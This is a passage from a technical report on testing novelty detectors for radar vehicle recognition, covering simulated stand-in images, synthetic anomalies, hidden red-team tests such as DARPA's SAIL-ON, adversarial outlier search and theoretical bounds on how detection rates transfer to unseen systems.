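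For a vehicle that nobody has measured, SAMPLE probably understates the gap between simulated and real images. Its makers even shifted the measured images to align each vehicle with its position in the matching simulated image, which is possible only if the vehicle's identity is known. In 2022, Camus and colleagues removed some of these advantages. The table shows the best accuracy on measured images, either from their tests of existing training methods or from earlier reports on the original set.

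| Simulated training images | Measured test images | Best accuracy | With random shifts in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMPLE | SAMPLE, aligned | 91% | – |
| SAMPLE | Not aligned, with other variants of the T-72 and BMP-2 added | 49% | 66% |
| Free 3D models from the internet | MSTAR, all directions | 27% | 54% |

The internet models contained errors an analyst would make when modelling a foreign vehicle. The truck was 40 centimetres too long, the bulldozer's blade was raised when it should have been on the ground, and a log tied to the anti-aircraft gun had the radar properties of metal.

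Better training methods have since made up for many of these errors. Camus and colleagues reached 75% in 2022 by randomly varying the resolution, noise and background and adding adversarial training. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, reached almost 88% with images from two simulators. These results show that a classifier can learn to ignore much of the gap, but they may not carry over to novelty detectors.

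Comparing the two simulators is also an easy way to test the stand-ins themselves. Salsa traces rays, while the older program, MOCEM, searches the 3D model for shapes that reflect radar strongly, such as plates and corners. In images of the same BMP-2, each program was closer to the measurement in some areas. If both programs simulate launchers from the same 3D model, and a detector flags 90% of one program's launchers but 50% of the other's, the detection rate depends heavily on the simulator.

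GANs can make simulated images look more like measured ones, and classifiers trained on such images have reached almost 95% accuracy. But the GANs need measured images for training, and Camus and colleagues report that the method failed on vehicle types that were not in the GAN's training data. Any hypothesised launcher would have this problem, because there are no measured images of it.

### Separating novelty from simulation

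A detector built on measured images may flag a simulated launcher because the launcher is new or only because the image is simulated. To find out which, the laboratory has to simulate known vehicles as well. The flag rates in this table are invented.

| | Known vehicles | New vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Measured images | 5% | Unknown |
| Simulated images | 70% | 90% |

Simulating the known vehicles raises the detector's flag rate from 5% to 70%. The evidence for novelty detection is therefore the difference of 20 percentage points between that 70% and the 90% flag rate for simulated new vehicles. Comparing 90% with 5% would overstate how strongly the detector responds to new vehicles.

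That difference does not supply the missing figure, because nobody knows how the effects of novelty and simulation combine:

- If novelty adds 20 points to measured images too, the detector will flag 25% of measured new vehicles.
- If novelty multiplies the odds of a flag by the same factor in both rows, it will flag 17%.
- If novelty and simulation trigger flags independently, it will flag 68%.

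The control can show that a detector responds to something about the new vehicles, but the laboratory should not report 90%, or any of these three figures, as the expected detection rate in the field.

The 20 points are also uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 28 points if each simulated group has 200 independent images. Images of one launcher from neighbouring angles are far from independent, so several designs seen from widely spaced angles provide more information than thousands of views of one design.

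Both simulated groups should use the same program, ground, angles and noise, and 3D models of similar quality. Otherwise, a detector may flag the launcher more often because its model is cruder than the tank's.

The detector that Rainey and colleagues tested is a real example of the problem. One version flagged 92% of clean simulated images of known vehicles but only 30% of measured ones. If a tester had given that version clean simulated images of a new vehicle, even a perfect detection rate would have been only 8 points above the rate for known vehicles. The same version flagged 1.3% of the simulated images of known vehicles when the noise used in training was added to them. A tester could obtain almost any detection rate by choosing the noise level.

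The same confound may affect the Air Force study of outlier exposure, in which Inkawhich compared simulated new vehicles with measured known ones. The large gain from exposure may have come partly from the detector responding to simulation.

*Visual Anomaly Synthesis for Model Selection Under Data Scarcity* (Pröll, Kraxner and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar control in industrial inspection. The study had 190 photographs of a water turbine, none showing damage, and used an image-editing model to add cracks, erosion and other defects, and to make edited images without defects. The detectors separated the defects from undamaged images with an average AUROC of 98.0%, but separated the defect-free edits from untouched photographs with an AUROC of only 58.3%, so traces of editing explain little of the first score.

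Pasting an object into a scene can also leave traces. In *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024), Camus, Louvigné and colleagues trained two networks to find vehicles, using simulated vehicles pasted into measured backgrounds. To check whether pasting had biased the networks, they tested them on measured vehicles in their original surroundings. The networks reached average precisions of 98% and 85%, compared with 89% and 91% for measured vehicles pasted into other backgrounds. They also pasted in simulated trees and houses, which a network that merely looked for signs of pasting would have reported as vehicles. They concluded that pasting had not biased their networks. To check a novelty detector in a similar way, a tester could cut out a measured tank and paste it onto similar ground. The detector should flag the altered image no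 more often than the original.

SAMPLE's pairs allow a more direct check. A laboratory can train on the measured images, holding out each vehicle in turn, and compare the detection rates for that vehicle's measured and simulated images. This would show how far simulated rates tend to be from measured ones. The error would probably be larger for a hypothesised launcher, because its 3D model can't match the real vehicle as closely.

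### Sampling conditions for whole scenarios

A scenario places known and new objects in one scene under varied conditions, and the tester has to decide which conditions to vary and how widely. A 2022 study by Camus and colleagues suggests varying conditions more widely the less is known about them. They simulated the radar accurately because its owner knows it, approximated the vehicles because an analyst knows them only in part, and varied the surroundings widely because nobody can know them in advance. The brightness of the background, for example, ranged over 15 decibels, a factor of about 32.

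Relying on a single guess can reduce accuracy. A simpler classifier trained at one fixed background brightness identified 43% of the measured images correctly when that brightness was close to the real level, but 26% when it was much too dark. The vehicles' configuration also affects accuracy, even without simulation. A classifier trained on measured images of one T-72 variant identified 93% of new images of that variant but only 72% of images of the other two. Turrets, fuel barrels and side skirts therefore belong on the list of conditions.

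The number of possible scenarios grows quickly as conditions are added. Camus and colleagues repeated their 21,600 images with 30 kinds of ground, producing 648,000 images in less than four hours. But these images varied only the vehicle, the viewing angle and the ground. If a scenario has six conditions (height angle, direction, ground roughness, soil moisture, traffic and jamming) and the tester divides each into ten levels, testing every combination would take a million scenarios.

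A tester who can run only a limited number of scenarios can spread them evenly across the test conditions with Latin hypercube sampling, which Steinbuss and Böhm recommend for artificial outliers when little is known about the genuine ones. For 200 scenarios, the method divides the range of each condition, such as jamming level, into 200 intervals and uses each interval once. A purely random draw might leave some jamming levels almost untested.

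"Coverage" can mean several things here. The table shows the share of possible combinations that 200 scenarios would include, on average, if the tester drew the levels at random.

| What the tester counts | Possible combinations | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of one condition | 10 | Practically 100% |
| Levels of two given conditions | 100 | 87% |
| Levels of three given conditions | 1,000 | 18% |
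| Levels of all six conditions | 1,000,000 | 0.02% |

"Full coverage" in a test report may mean only that every level of each test condition appeared once. If a detector fails only when wet ground, heavy traffic and strong jamming occur together, such a test could easily miss the failure. The coverage figure also leaves out any condition the tester did not think of.

Sampling scenarios evenly across conditions is good for finding weaknesses but gives a misleading average detection rate. Suppose a detector catches 95% of launchers when there is no jamming and 60% when there is. If half of the test scenarios include jamming, the average is 77.5%. If jamming occurs in 10% of real encounters, the real average is 91.5%. The tester should report the two rates separately, because any figure for the share of jammed encounters in a future war is a guess.

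In 2024, Camus and colleagues placed one to three simulated vehicles at random in each measured background, including on top of buildings and forests, which they believed would make the networks more robust in training. In a test of a novelty detector, however, a tank on a roof is unusual even if the tank is a known type, so a flag would be hard to interpret. Pasting vehicles into a background also leaves out echoes between a vehicle and a nearby wall. Similar echoes from the ground changed the accuracy of Salsa-trained classifiers by up to 8.5 points.

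All images from one scenario share the same terrain, weather and vehicles, so 1,000 images from 20 scenarios may provide little more information than 20 independent images.

### Choosing a detector with synthetic anomalies

Synthetic anomalies may rank detectors correctly even if they give the wrong detection rate. Pröll and colleagues tested this on MVTec AD, a public set of photographs of 15 products and materials with real defects. All their detectors used PatchCore, which flags an image if one of its patches is unlike every stored patch from undamaged examples. They varied the network that computes the features, the image size and other settings, chose the version with the best AUROC on synthetic defects, then checked its AUROC on real ones.

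The table shows how many percentage points of AUROC the chosen version fell below the best available version for each product. The first row is a demanding comparison because it uses the single version that did best overall on the real defects.

| Basis for the choice | Average shortfall | Worst product |
|---|---|---|
| One version for all products, chosen with real defects | 2.9 | 10.5 |
| Slightest synthetic defects | 1.6 | 4.3 |
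| Second level of severity | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Third level | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| Most severe synthetic defects | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| All four levels | 1.7 | 5.0 |

The slightest defects were the most useful for comparing versions, probably because almost every version catches a severe defect. For radar, this suggests ranking detectors on simulated variants of known vehicles before testing them on anything more unusual.

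More realistic synthetic defects led to better choices of detector version. In a smaller comparison, the shortfall was 1.0 points for the new method, 1.1 for another modern image generator and 2.7 for an older method with cruder defects, compared with 3.8 for the single best version. When the detectors had to mark where a defect was, the versions chosen with synthetic defects did slightly worse than the single best version, perhaps because the edited areas were larger than real defects.

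A less encouraging result comes from *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025), where validation scores were always high and usually perfect on synthetic anomalies and known types, but could be low on unknown types. When every detector is nearly perfect on a test, its results cannot be used to rank them.

*What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) examines detectors of unusual graphs, such as molecules with an odd structure. Six methods of choosing a detector version without real labels, some of which used artificial anomalies, fell 4.1 to 5.2 points short of choosing with the test labels. The method that came closest used only normal data, so artificial anomalies brought no clear benefit there.

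These studies probably differ because some researchers could imagine the real anomalies better than others. Engineers know what a scratched bottle or an eroded turbine looks like, and Pröll and colleagues had a language model collect descriptions of typical damage from the literature, but no such literature exists for an undisclosed launcher. *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025), which studies faults audible inside electric cars, notes that synthetic faults are a poor guide if the real ones differ greatly from them.

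*We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) finds that existing ways of choosing a detector without labels have limited benefit. It proposes relying on results from datasets with the same kinds of data and anomaly. For a radar laboratory, the closest match is again SAMPLE. The laboratory can hold out one vehicle, choose a detector using simulated images of it, and see how far the choice falls short on the measured images. If the shortfall is large for several of the ten vehicles, the laboratory has little reason to use simulated launchers to choose which detector to buy.

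## Testing with anomalies built by an independent red team

If a detector's designers decide what a simulated unknown launcher looks like, they will tend to imagine the launchers they had in mind when they built the detector. A red team is a separate group that invents the anomalies and keeps them secret until after the test. It can simulate them, build physical mock-ups or borrow unfamiliar equipment.

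### Why designers should not write the test

Suppose a detector's designers expect new vehicles to have unusual hulls. They choose features that respond to hull shape, then test the detector on vehicles with unusual hulls, and it does well. Neither the detector nor the test accounts for a new missile on a familiar truck. Careful and honest designers can make this mistake because they base the detector and the test on the same assumption.

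Cohen reports in *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* that Mayank Kejriwal, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, argues that researchers tailor their systems to familiar benchmarks even when they don't mean to. Kejriwal wants evaluators to keep their tests secret from developers, much as in blind clinical trials, and wants funding agencies to require plans for doing so.

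A few years earlier, DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), a call for research proposals, had similarly criticized studies in which the same researchers developed a solution and created the novelty used to test it. The programme that followed is the largest attempt described here to separate these two jobs.

### DARPA's SAIL-ON programme

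In SAIL-ON, which ran from 2019 to 2023, ten design teams built AI agents that had to notice and adapt to sudden changes in their surroundings, and six evaluation teams built the tests. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes a firewall between the two groups that kept the novelties hidden from both the agents and their designers. Each agent also had to work in several domains, which made it harder to design one around a single test. The domains included Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds, recognizing images, and recognizing people's activities from sensors in their homes.

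Under DARPA's plan, the firewall would still let the design and evaluation teams revise the list of novelty types together, so designers would know what kinds of change to expect but not the particular changes. Designers could also build their own novelties for practice. An organization could bid for both roles if it explained how it would keep its agent from gaining an advantage on its own test. DARPA preferred software that generated unpredictable novelties to software that picked them from a long prepared list, presumably because designers could guess or learn what was on a list.

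An air force could test a radar detector in a similar way. The designers would hand over a finished detector, with its threshold already set on known data. The red team would receive a description of the known data and supply the test images, and a third party would run the test and keep the answers secret. The secrecy would protect the test much less if the designers could change the threshold after seeing the scores.

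### Eight types of novelty

The SAIL-ON teams revised their list of novelty types several times. The table gives the final version, with military examples mostly from *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* by Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues.

| Type | What is new | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things with no will of their own | An embassy that forces must not hit stands near the target |
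| Agents | Things that pursue aims | An enemy air-defence missile has a longer range |
| Actions | How other agents behave | A fixed missile site starts to move |
| Relations | Static links between several things | A target is harder to destroy than expected |
| Interactions | How things affect one another | Aircraft can communicate over a different distance |
| Environment | Conditions independent of any one thing | Weather changes the speed of aircraft |
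| Goals | What other agents want | Enemy aircraft patrol a different area |
| Events | Series of changes that no agent's action directly causes | An advanced enemy aircraft appears |

The boundaries between the types are loose. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) used an earlier version of the list, in which the sixth type was "rules". It put a harder target under interactions, whereas the later paper put it under relations. A score for "relations" therefore means little unless the tester also states what was changed.

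Some of the types hardly apply to a detector that works on single radar images. An enemy aircraft with a new goal may look the same as before, and only its movements over time would reveal the change. The list is still useful for prompting ideas that a red team might miss if it thought only of new vehicles. "Relations" might suggest a known tank on the back of a transporter, and "interactions" might suggest two vehicles parked so close together that their echoes mix.

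### One trial and its detection measures

A SAIL-ON trial is a series of inputs, such as games of Monopoly or days of sensor readings. The first inputs are familiar, but at some point the evaluators introduce a novelty without warning, and it lasts until the end of the trial. A second agent that cannot detect novelty goes through the same trial for comparison. If its performance hardly drops, the novelty made little difference to the task.

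Three measures describe detection:

- the share of trials correctly detected, meaning that the agent reports novelty after it begins and not before;
- the number of new inputs that pass before detection, averaged over the correctly detected trials only;
- the share of trials with a false alarm, meaning that the agent reports novelty before there is any.

The table shows five invented trials of 100 inputs each.

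| Trial | First new input | First flagged input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 44 | Detected after 3 missed inputs |
| 2 | 35 | 20 | False alarm |
| 3 | 50 | 59 | Detected after 9 missed inputs |
| 4 | 38 | None | Missed |
| 5 | 45 | 45 | Detected at once |

The agent correctly detects the novelty in three of the five trials (60%), after letting an average of four new inputs pass. It raises a false alarm in one trial (20%) and misses the novelty in the other (20%). None of the three measures gives the miss rate directly.

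The second measure can improve when a detector gets worse. If the agent had never noticed the novelty in trial 3, its average delay would have fallen from 4 inputs to 1.5, because the slow detection would no longer count. The share of trials correctly detected would also have fallen, to 40%.

The first measure can also mislead, because even a random alarm will probably go off during a long trial. Suppose that each trial has 200 inputs, the novelty begins after the first 40, and a detector ignores its inputs and flags 1% of them at random. It raises no false alarm in the first 40 inputs in 67% of trials, and it flags at least one of the next 160 in 80%. Multiplying the two gives 53% of trials "correctly detected". The other measures reveal the problem, since the detector raises false alarms in 33% of trials and takes about 60 inputs to respond.

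The share of trials with a false alarm also depends on the trial's length. With 80 familiar inputs instead of 40, the same random detector would raise a false alarm in 55% of trials, although its false-alarm rate per input is still 1%. A tester who borrows the SAIL-ON design for a radar detector should therefore also report the false-alarm and detection rates per image.

### A hidden test on sensor data

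Games differ greatly from military sensing, but one SAIL-ON test used data from motion, door, light and temperature sensors in four homes. *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, by Holder, Eaves and colleagues, describes an agent called OTACON that had to recognize which of 11 activities, such as cooking or sleeping, a resident was doing. OTACON estimates how improbable each new set of readings is and reports novelty when these estimates shift. Its developers learned what the novelties were only after the test.

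Each type of novelty had 90 trials. Each trial covered 200 days, and the novelty began between day 30 and day 50. The sixth type is called "rules", as in the earlier list.

| Type | Change in the home | Correctly detected | False alarm | Average delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | More sensors start working | 17% | 0% | 103 |
| Agents | The resident's habits change | 94% | 3% | 14 |
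| Actions | Some or all data come from another resident | 90% | 2% | 7 |
| Relations | Sensors in one room stop working | 17% | 1% | 95 |
| Interactions | Visitors arrive | 91% | 9% | 1 |
| Rules | Cold makes motion sensors trigger more often | 57% | 11% | 37 |
| Goals | The resident pretends to go out | 87% | 0% | 19 |
| Events | The daily routine speeds up | 22% | 0% | 48 |

Averaging the eight types would give about 59%, which describes none of them well. OTACON usually detected changes in people's behaviour but missed most cases of sensors appearing or failing. Holder, Eaves and colleagues point out that these sensor changes barely affected its accuracy, so there was little need to detect them. That would not justify similar misses by a radar detector, because the operator needs the warning even when the classifier's output looks normal.

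OTACON's result for cold weather is better than it looks beside the random detector's 53%. OTACON correctly detected 57%, while a random detector with false alarms in only 11% of trials would have correctly detected about 33%.

The study also shows how much an open test can inflate a method's results. For comparison, the researchers ran a standard statistical test for changes in the sensor data. With its usual settings, it raised false alarms in almost every trial. They then tuned it, apparently on the test trials, and it correctly detected 90% of the cold-weather trials, far more than OTACON, whose developers could not tune it on the hidden novelties. Even after tuning, the statistical test raised false alarms in 63% to 88% of trials for five of the other novelty types.

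After each prediction in the test, OTACON received its accuracy so far that day, and the researchers credit part of its success to this information. A radar detector on patrol would not get this feedback, so the scores carry over to military sensing less easily than the test design does.

### The military simulation

SAIL-ON also had a military domain, which DARPA assigned to a government team. Chadwick and colleagues describe an early scenario in which a fighter must destroy an ammunition store while avoiding two missile launchers. When the testers increased the missiles' range, the AI planner did not detect the change. It kept sending aircraft along the same route, and the launchers kept shooting them down.

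Chao and colleagues tested a more adaptable agent, HYDRA, in a larger version of the scenario. HYDRA's aircraft had to destroy a radar station in an area with ten enemy radars, a missile launcher and several other sites. After each battle, HYDRA compared the outcome with its prediction. If the gap was large enough, it reported novelty and changed its model of the world until the predictions fitted better, for example by assuming a longer missile range.

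The researchers ran campaigns of 20 battles and introduced a novelty at a random point. They tested six of the eight novelty types, leaving out actions and interactions. In a simplified simulator, HYDRA detected all six every time without false alarms. The next table shows its results for the four types tested in a more realistic simulator, which had more noise and randomness.

| Novelty | Detected | False alarms | Target destroyed afterwards | Aircraft surviving afterwards |
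|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected site near the target | 100% | 0% | 5% | 100% |
| Longer missile range | 100% | 22% | 9% | 64% |
| Harder target | 100% | 17% | 64% | 93% |
| Severe weather | 94% | 0% | 71% | 100% |

After these changes, a version of the agent that could not detect novelty always either failed to destroy the target or also hit the protected site. HYDRA was clearly more useful, but it raised false alarms in the realistic simulator and none in the simple one. A tester who had used only the simple simulator would have reported a perfect detector.

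The detection figures are weaker evidence than they look. In the first row, HYDRA received the protected site's location in a simulated news report, so it had nothing to detect. The low rate of destroyed targets in that row is correct, because HYDRA was meant to abort. In the other rows, HYDRA relied on the outcome of a battle, sometimes after losing an aircraft, whereas a novelty detector must warn people before they act on the classifier's label.

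HYDRA could also detect a novelty for the wrong reason. When new enemy aircraft shot down HYDRA's aircraft, it often inferred that the missile launcher had a longer range. It then chose a route farther from the launcher, which happened to avoid the enemy aircraft too. The test counted this as a detection. A similar test would credit a radar detector for flagging a new vehicle even if the detector had only reacted to unfamiliar ground.

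This test was probably not blind, either. Four of the seven authors had also helped write the earlier description of the military scenario, and the researchers chose by hand which parts of HYDRA's model it could change. These included missile range, the strength of targets, weather zones and protected sites near a target, which closely match the novelties in the table. DARPA's original plan may have made this hard to avoid, because it assigned the government team both to build the military novelties and to adapt the agents to the military test.

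### Verifying hidden tests and grading their difficulty

Holder, Langley and colleagues consider it essential to hide the novelties and the methods of generating them, but report that this made it difficult for peer reviewers to verify results. Publishing the test afterwards, as the smart-home researchers did with their software and data, makes results easier to check, but designers can then study the test, so it can't serve as a hidden test again.

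The details of a military detector's test may have to stay secret for years. Before the test, the red team could write down its anomalies, the correct answers and the scoring rules, and deposit a sealed copy with an independent office. Reviewers with security clearance could then check that nobody had dropped an awkward case or changed an answer after seeing the scores. They could also judge for themselves whether the anomalies were good ones, which the sealed copy would not prove.

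SAIL-ON also found no clear way to measure how difficult a novelty is before an agent encounters it. Difficulty depends on the agent as well as the novelty. The smart-home researchers graded each change as easy, medium or hard to adapt to, but the hard changes tended to be easier to detect because they disrupted the agent more. The grades were unreliable even for adaptation. When the resident pretended to go out more often, the agent's accuracy fell further at first but recovered sooner, probably because it had more examples to learn from.

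Grades based on a physical quantity can mislead in the same way. Chadwick and colleagues proposed drawing missile ranges from bell curves centred on 50 kilometres for an easy novelty, 55 for a medium one and 60 for a hard one. With the spreads they suggested, an "easy" missile would outrange a "medium" one about 6% of the time. Also, a longer range makes a missile more dangerous to the aircraft but not necessarily harder to notice.

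An overall red-team score depends heavily on which anomalies the team chose. If one company's detector catches 80% of one team's anomalies and a rival's catches 60% of another team's, the second detector may still be better. To compare the two, an air force has to test both on the same hidden set of anomalies.

Agents in the programme sometimes coped well with a novelty they had not detected accurately, because their methods did not depend on the part of the world that had changed. Being able to describe a novelty did not help them much to adapt to it. A radar tester should therefore score the classifier and the detector separately, because either may work when the other fails.

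### Automated search for missed outliers

Software can try many more designs than a red team can examine by hand, and keep those that a detector is most likely to miss. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, using detectors whose known data were the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. For outliers, they used an image generator to create new pictures of house numbers and faces, and searched for the ones with the lowest novelty scores.

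The table covers the six detectors that scored above 99% on the ordinary house numbers. It compares their AUROCs on the ordinary test pictures with their AUROCs on the worst pictures the search found.

| Detector | House numbers, ordinary → searched | Faces, ordinary → searched |
|---|---|---|
| CSI | 99.8% → 89.3% | 89.0% → 48.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 99.7% → 62.0% | 99.2% → 73.6% |
| ROWL | 99.7% → 65.9% | 99.1% → 55.9% |
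| ATOM | 99.6% → 61.6% | 99.8% → 77.1% |
| SNGP | 99.4% → 48.8% | 88.2% → 14.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.3% → 16.9% | 79.6% → 4.6% |

The six detectors score within 0.5 percentage points of one another on the ordinary house numbers, but their scores span more than 70 points on the searched ones, so the search reveals differences that the fixed test missed. The ranking also depends on the kind of outlier. CSI, which learns its features by comparing altered copies of images, is far ahead on the searched house numbers but does no better than guessing on the searched faces.

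The Mahalanobis detector did worst even though the researchers had tuned some of its settings on other pictures from the same outlier sets. Tuning gave it an excellent score on ordinary pictures of house numbers, but it still failed to detect some pictures similar to them.

These AUROCs describe the worst cases the search could find, so they are a poor guide to how often a detector would miss a typical outlier. The blind spots are still real, and they differ between detectors. One confidently accepted pictures with a strong pink or cyan tint, and another accepted faces with a certain expression. Detectors of similar design often shared failures, but outlier exposure and CSI each caught the other's worst cases. Running two unlike detectors together might catch more new vehicles, though it would probably also raise more false alarms.

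For radar, the search could run over simulated launchers with different shapes, equipment and viewing angles. It would share the weaknesses of any simulated scenario, and it might turn up launchers that the detector misses only because of errors in the simulator. An analyst should check whether each apparent failure is physically plausible, and the laboratory should confirm the important ones with a mock-up where it can.

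If the search finds nothing, that result applies only to the variations the search could produce. A generator trained on house numbers will never produce a cat, however long the search runs, and a simulator with 30 kinds of launcher cannot produce a launcher that works on a principle nobody has modelled.

### Robustness tests

Robustness tests are narrower and check whether a detector still works when someone deliberately makes tiny changes to an image. A person would not notice these changes, but they can raise or lower the novelty score. Detectors often do very badly in the many published tests of this kind.

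*RODEO* compares eight earlier detectors on 11 sets of images, including photographs, medical scans and factory products. Their average AUROCs ranged from 63% to 90% on unaltered images, but fell to between 0.3% and 32% when both known images and outliers were altered to mislead the detectors. An AUROC near zero means that a detector almost always rated the altered outliers as more familiar than the altered known images.

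The paper's own detector, which uses adversarial training, averaged 84% without interference and 64% with it. Two other forms of interference gave nearly the same result. The detector did much worse on some tests, such as factory defects, where interference lowered its score from 62% to 15%. Several of the older detectors also beat it on unaltered images, so the protection worsens performance when nobody is interfering.

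An adversary who could alter the image file would be a serious threat to an unprotected detector, but most adversaries can only change the scene that the sensor records. Adding armour to a vehicle or moving it changes a radar image in ways that tiny adjustments to each pixel do not imitate. The detector may also miss a new vehicle that nobody designed to evade it.

A detector that passes one kind of robustness test may fail another. Yoon and colleagues tested three detectors whose training was meant to protect them against small pixel changes. The detectors had AUROCs of 94% to 99% on ordinary pictures of house numbers, but these fell to between 57% and 75% when a search rotated, moved, stretched or resized the pictures. Testers should therefore always state which kind of change a robustness score covers, and should not count the score as evidence that the detector will catch a new launcher.

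### How far red-team results can be trusted

If a detector with a fixed threshold accepts images of a plausible new launcher in a red-team test, that is firm evidence of a blind spot, however many other launchers the detector flags. Once the tester has ruled out contamination, leaks and differences in image processing, the designers have a specific problem to work on.

Passes are much weaker evidence, because they apply only to the anomalies in the test. Catching 19 of a red team's 20 designs does not show that a detector will catch 95% of an adversary's new systems, because the red team did not and could not draw its designs at random from those systems. Confidence bounds over outlier families can more exactly describe the range of anomalies the red team thought of, but they do not cover anomalies outside that range.

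Practical limits narrow that range further. The smart-home testers left out new activities, perhaps the most obvious novelty for an activity recognizer, because they had no real data on them. Chadwick and colleagues wanted their event novelties to be "reasonable and realistic", which is sensible but could exclude a weapon that surprises everyone. Military planners often take their examples from past surprises, such as the Soviet missile that shot down a U-2 spy plane thought to be out of reach. Holder, Langley and colleagues concede that the true test cases are those nobody has considered yet, even in simulation.

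Once the designers have fixed a failure, the anomaly that exposed it can no longer serve as an unseen outlier. Each new round of testing therefore needs new anomalies, preferably from people who did not work on the previous round.

A second red team can show whether the first has missed much. Suppose one team finds eight weaknesses in a detector and a second finds six, including four that the first also found. Together they have found ten. If the teams worked independently and every weakness was equally easy to find, the second team's six would be a fair sample of all weaknesses. The first team found four of those six, or two-thirds, so its eight would be about two-thirds of the total. That suggests 12 weaknesses, two of them still undiscovered. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

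For red teams, the estimate is likely to be too low. Two teams from the same armed forces have read the same intelligence reports and studied the same past wars, so they will tend to find the same weaknesses, and a large overlap makes the search look more complete than it is. Adding people from allied forces, people from other professions or people who have worked with foreign equipment would make the teams less alike. The estimate would still miss a weakness that appears only with a weapon none of them can imagine.

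## Why scores may not carry over to unseen adversary systems

Stand-in tests measure the detection rate for outliers the tester has, but the air force wants the rate for a launcher nobody has recorded. Probability theory bounds the gap between the two rates, but only loosely.

### The largest possible gap between two detection rates

A detector with a fixed threshold flags every image in some set $B$ and accepts all others. Let $P$ be the distribution of the stand-ins and $Q$ the distribution of images of the new launcher. The two detection rates are then $P(B)$ and $Q(B)$. The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains:

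$$d_{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never produce the same image. "The detector flags the image" is one of the events $A$, so

$$|P(B) - Q(B)| \leq d_{TV}(P,Q)$$

If the detector flags 95% of the stand-ins and the distance is 0.3, it will flag between 65% and 100% of the launcher's images.

To see how the worst case could arise, suppose that images differ only in which part of the vehicle returns the strongest echo.

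| Strongest echo | Share of stand-in images | Share of launcher images | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull corner | 40% | 20% | Flags all |
| Cab | 30% | 20% | Flags all |
| Wheels | 25% | 25% | Flags all |
| Raised launch tube | 5% | 35% | Accepts all |

The largest difference in probability for any event is 30 percentage points, so the distance is 0.3. The detector catches 95% of the stand-ins and 65% of the launcher's images. If it had instead missed only one in eight hull-corner images, it would still have caught 95% of the stand-ins, but 97.5% of the launcher's images. The two cases have the same score and distance, and differ only in which images the detector misses.

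The bound applies to the true rates, so sampling error widens the range further. If the measured rate of 95% comes from flagging 190 of 200 independent stand-ins, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate starts at about 91%, and the launcher's rate could be as low as 61%.

A distance of 0.3 is also optimistic. At that distance, an ideal observer shown one image, equally likely to come from either source, could identify its source correctly only about two times in three. The observer would probably do much better with two different vehicles seen by a good radar. If the observer were always right, the distance would be 1 and the bound would allow any detection rate from 0% to 100%.

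In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues prove a similar bound on a classifier's error when its data change, using twice the total variation distance. They point out that nobody can estimate this distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. It is also stricter than necessary, because it covers every event, including ones no detector would use. The survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) notes that the distance tends to be very large.

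Ben-David and colleagues therefore use a smaller distance that covers only the events a given type of classifier can pick out. To estimate it, a tester trains a classifier to separate samples from the two sources. The better it separates them, the larger the distance. The samples need no labels, but they must come from both sources, and the tester has none of the launcher. If the tester had a few hundred images of the launcher, the distance would be unnecessary, because the tester could measure the detection rate directly by running the detector on them.

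A detector's detection rate on unseen adversary systems is also hard to predict. Several methods attempt a similar task, predicting a classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar data without labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares ten of them on 29 datasets and finds that they work on artificially corrupted images but perform poorly on varied natural changes. These methods also need unlabelled examples of the new data, which are not available for unseen adversary systems.

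### Features that expose one outlier and hide another

The detection rate can fall when the distance is large, but it does not always. It often falls because the classifier never learned the features that would reveal the new object. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a network that learned to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy. With dogs as outliers, the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 53.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Dogs share the features that separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks, so training gave the network no reason to learn how cats and dogs differ. Similarly, a radar classifier that can recognize its ten vehicles by their hulls and turrets may ignore the launch rails that would reveal a new system.

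To find out how often a network's features fail to separate outliers from known images, researchers trained a simple linear classifier on the features of four ImageNet networks, using labelled examples of both kinds of image. Real detectors don't have labelled outliers to learn from, yet even with them the classifier could not fully separate the two on difficult outlier sets. The researchers consider the remaining errors impossible to remove with those features, although a more flexible classifier might remove some of them. Larger networks learn more features, but progress is slow. Even a very large network trained on internet-scale data fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on one difficult set.

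Other failures occur when the network has learned the right features but the detector has no information about which ones to rely on. The researchers searched for the directions in feature space that best separated each outlier set from the familiar data, then computed the Mahalanobis distance using only those directions. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set, ImageNet-OOD, made the detector significantly worse at detecting textures and nature photographs. Similarly, a laboratory that selected features to detect held-out tanks could make its detector worse at detecting launchers.

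Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much of the gain from fitting a detector to outliers remains when the outliers change. They fitted a linear score to the features of known images and outliers, then tested it on new images from an outlier dataset used in the fitting and on an outlier dataset they had left out. For comparison, they tested a score that uses no outliers.

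| Known data | AUROC without fitting | Fitted, same outlier dataset | Fitted, new outlier dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 89.1% | 98.9% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.8% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

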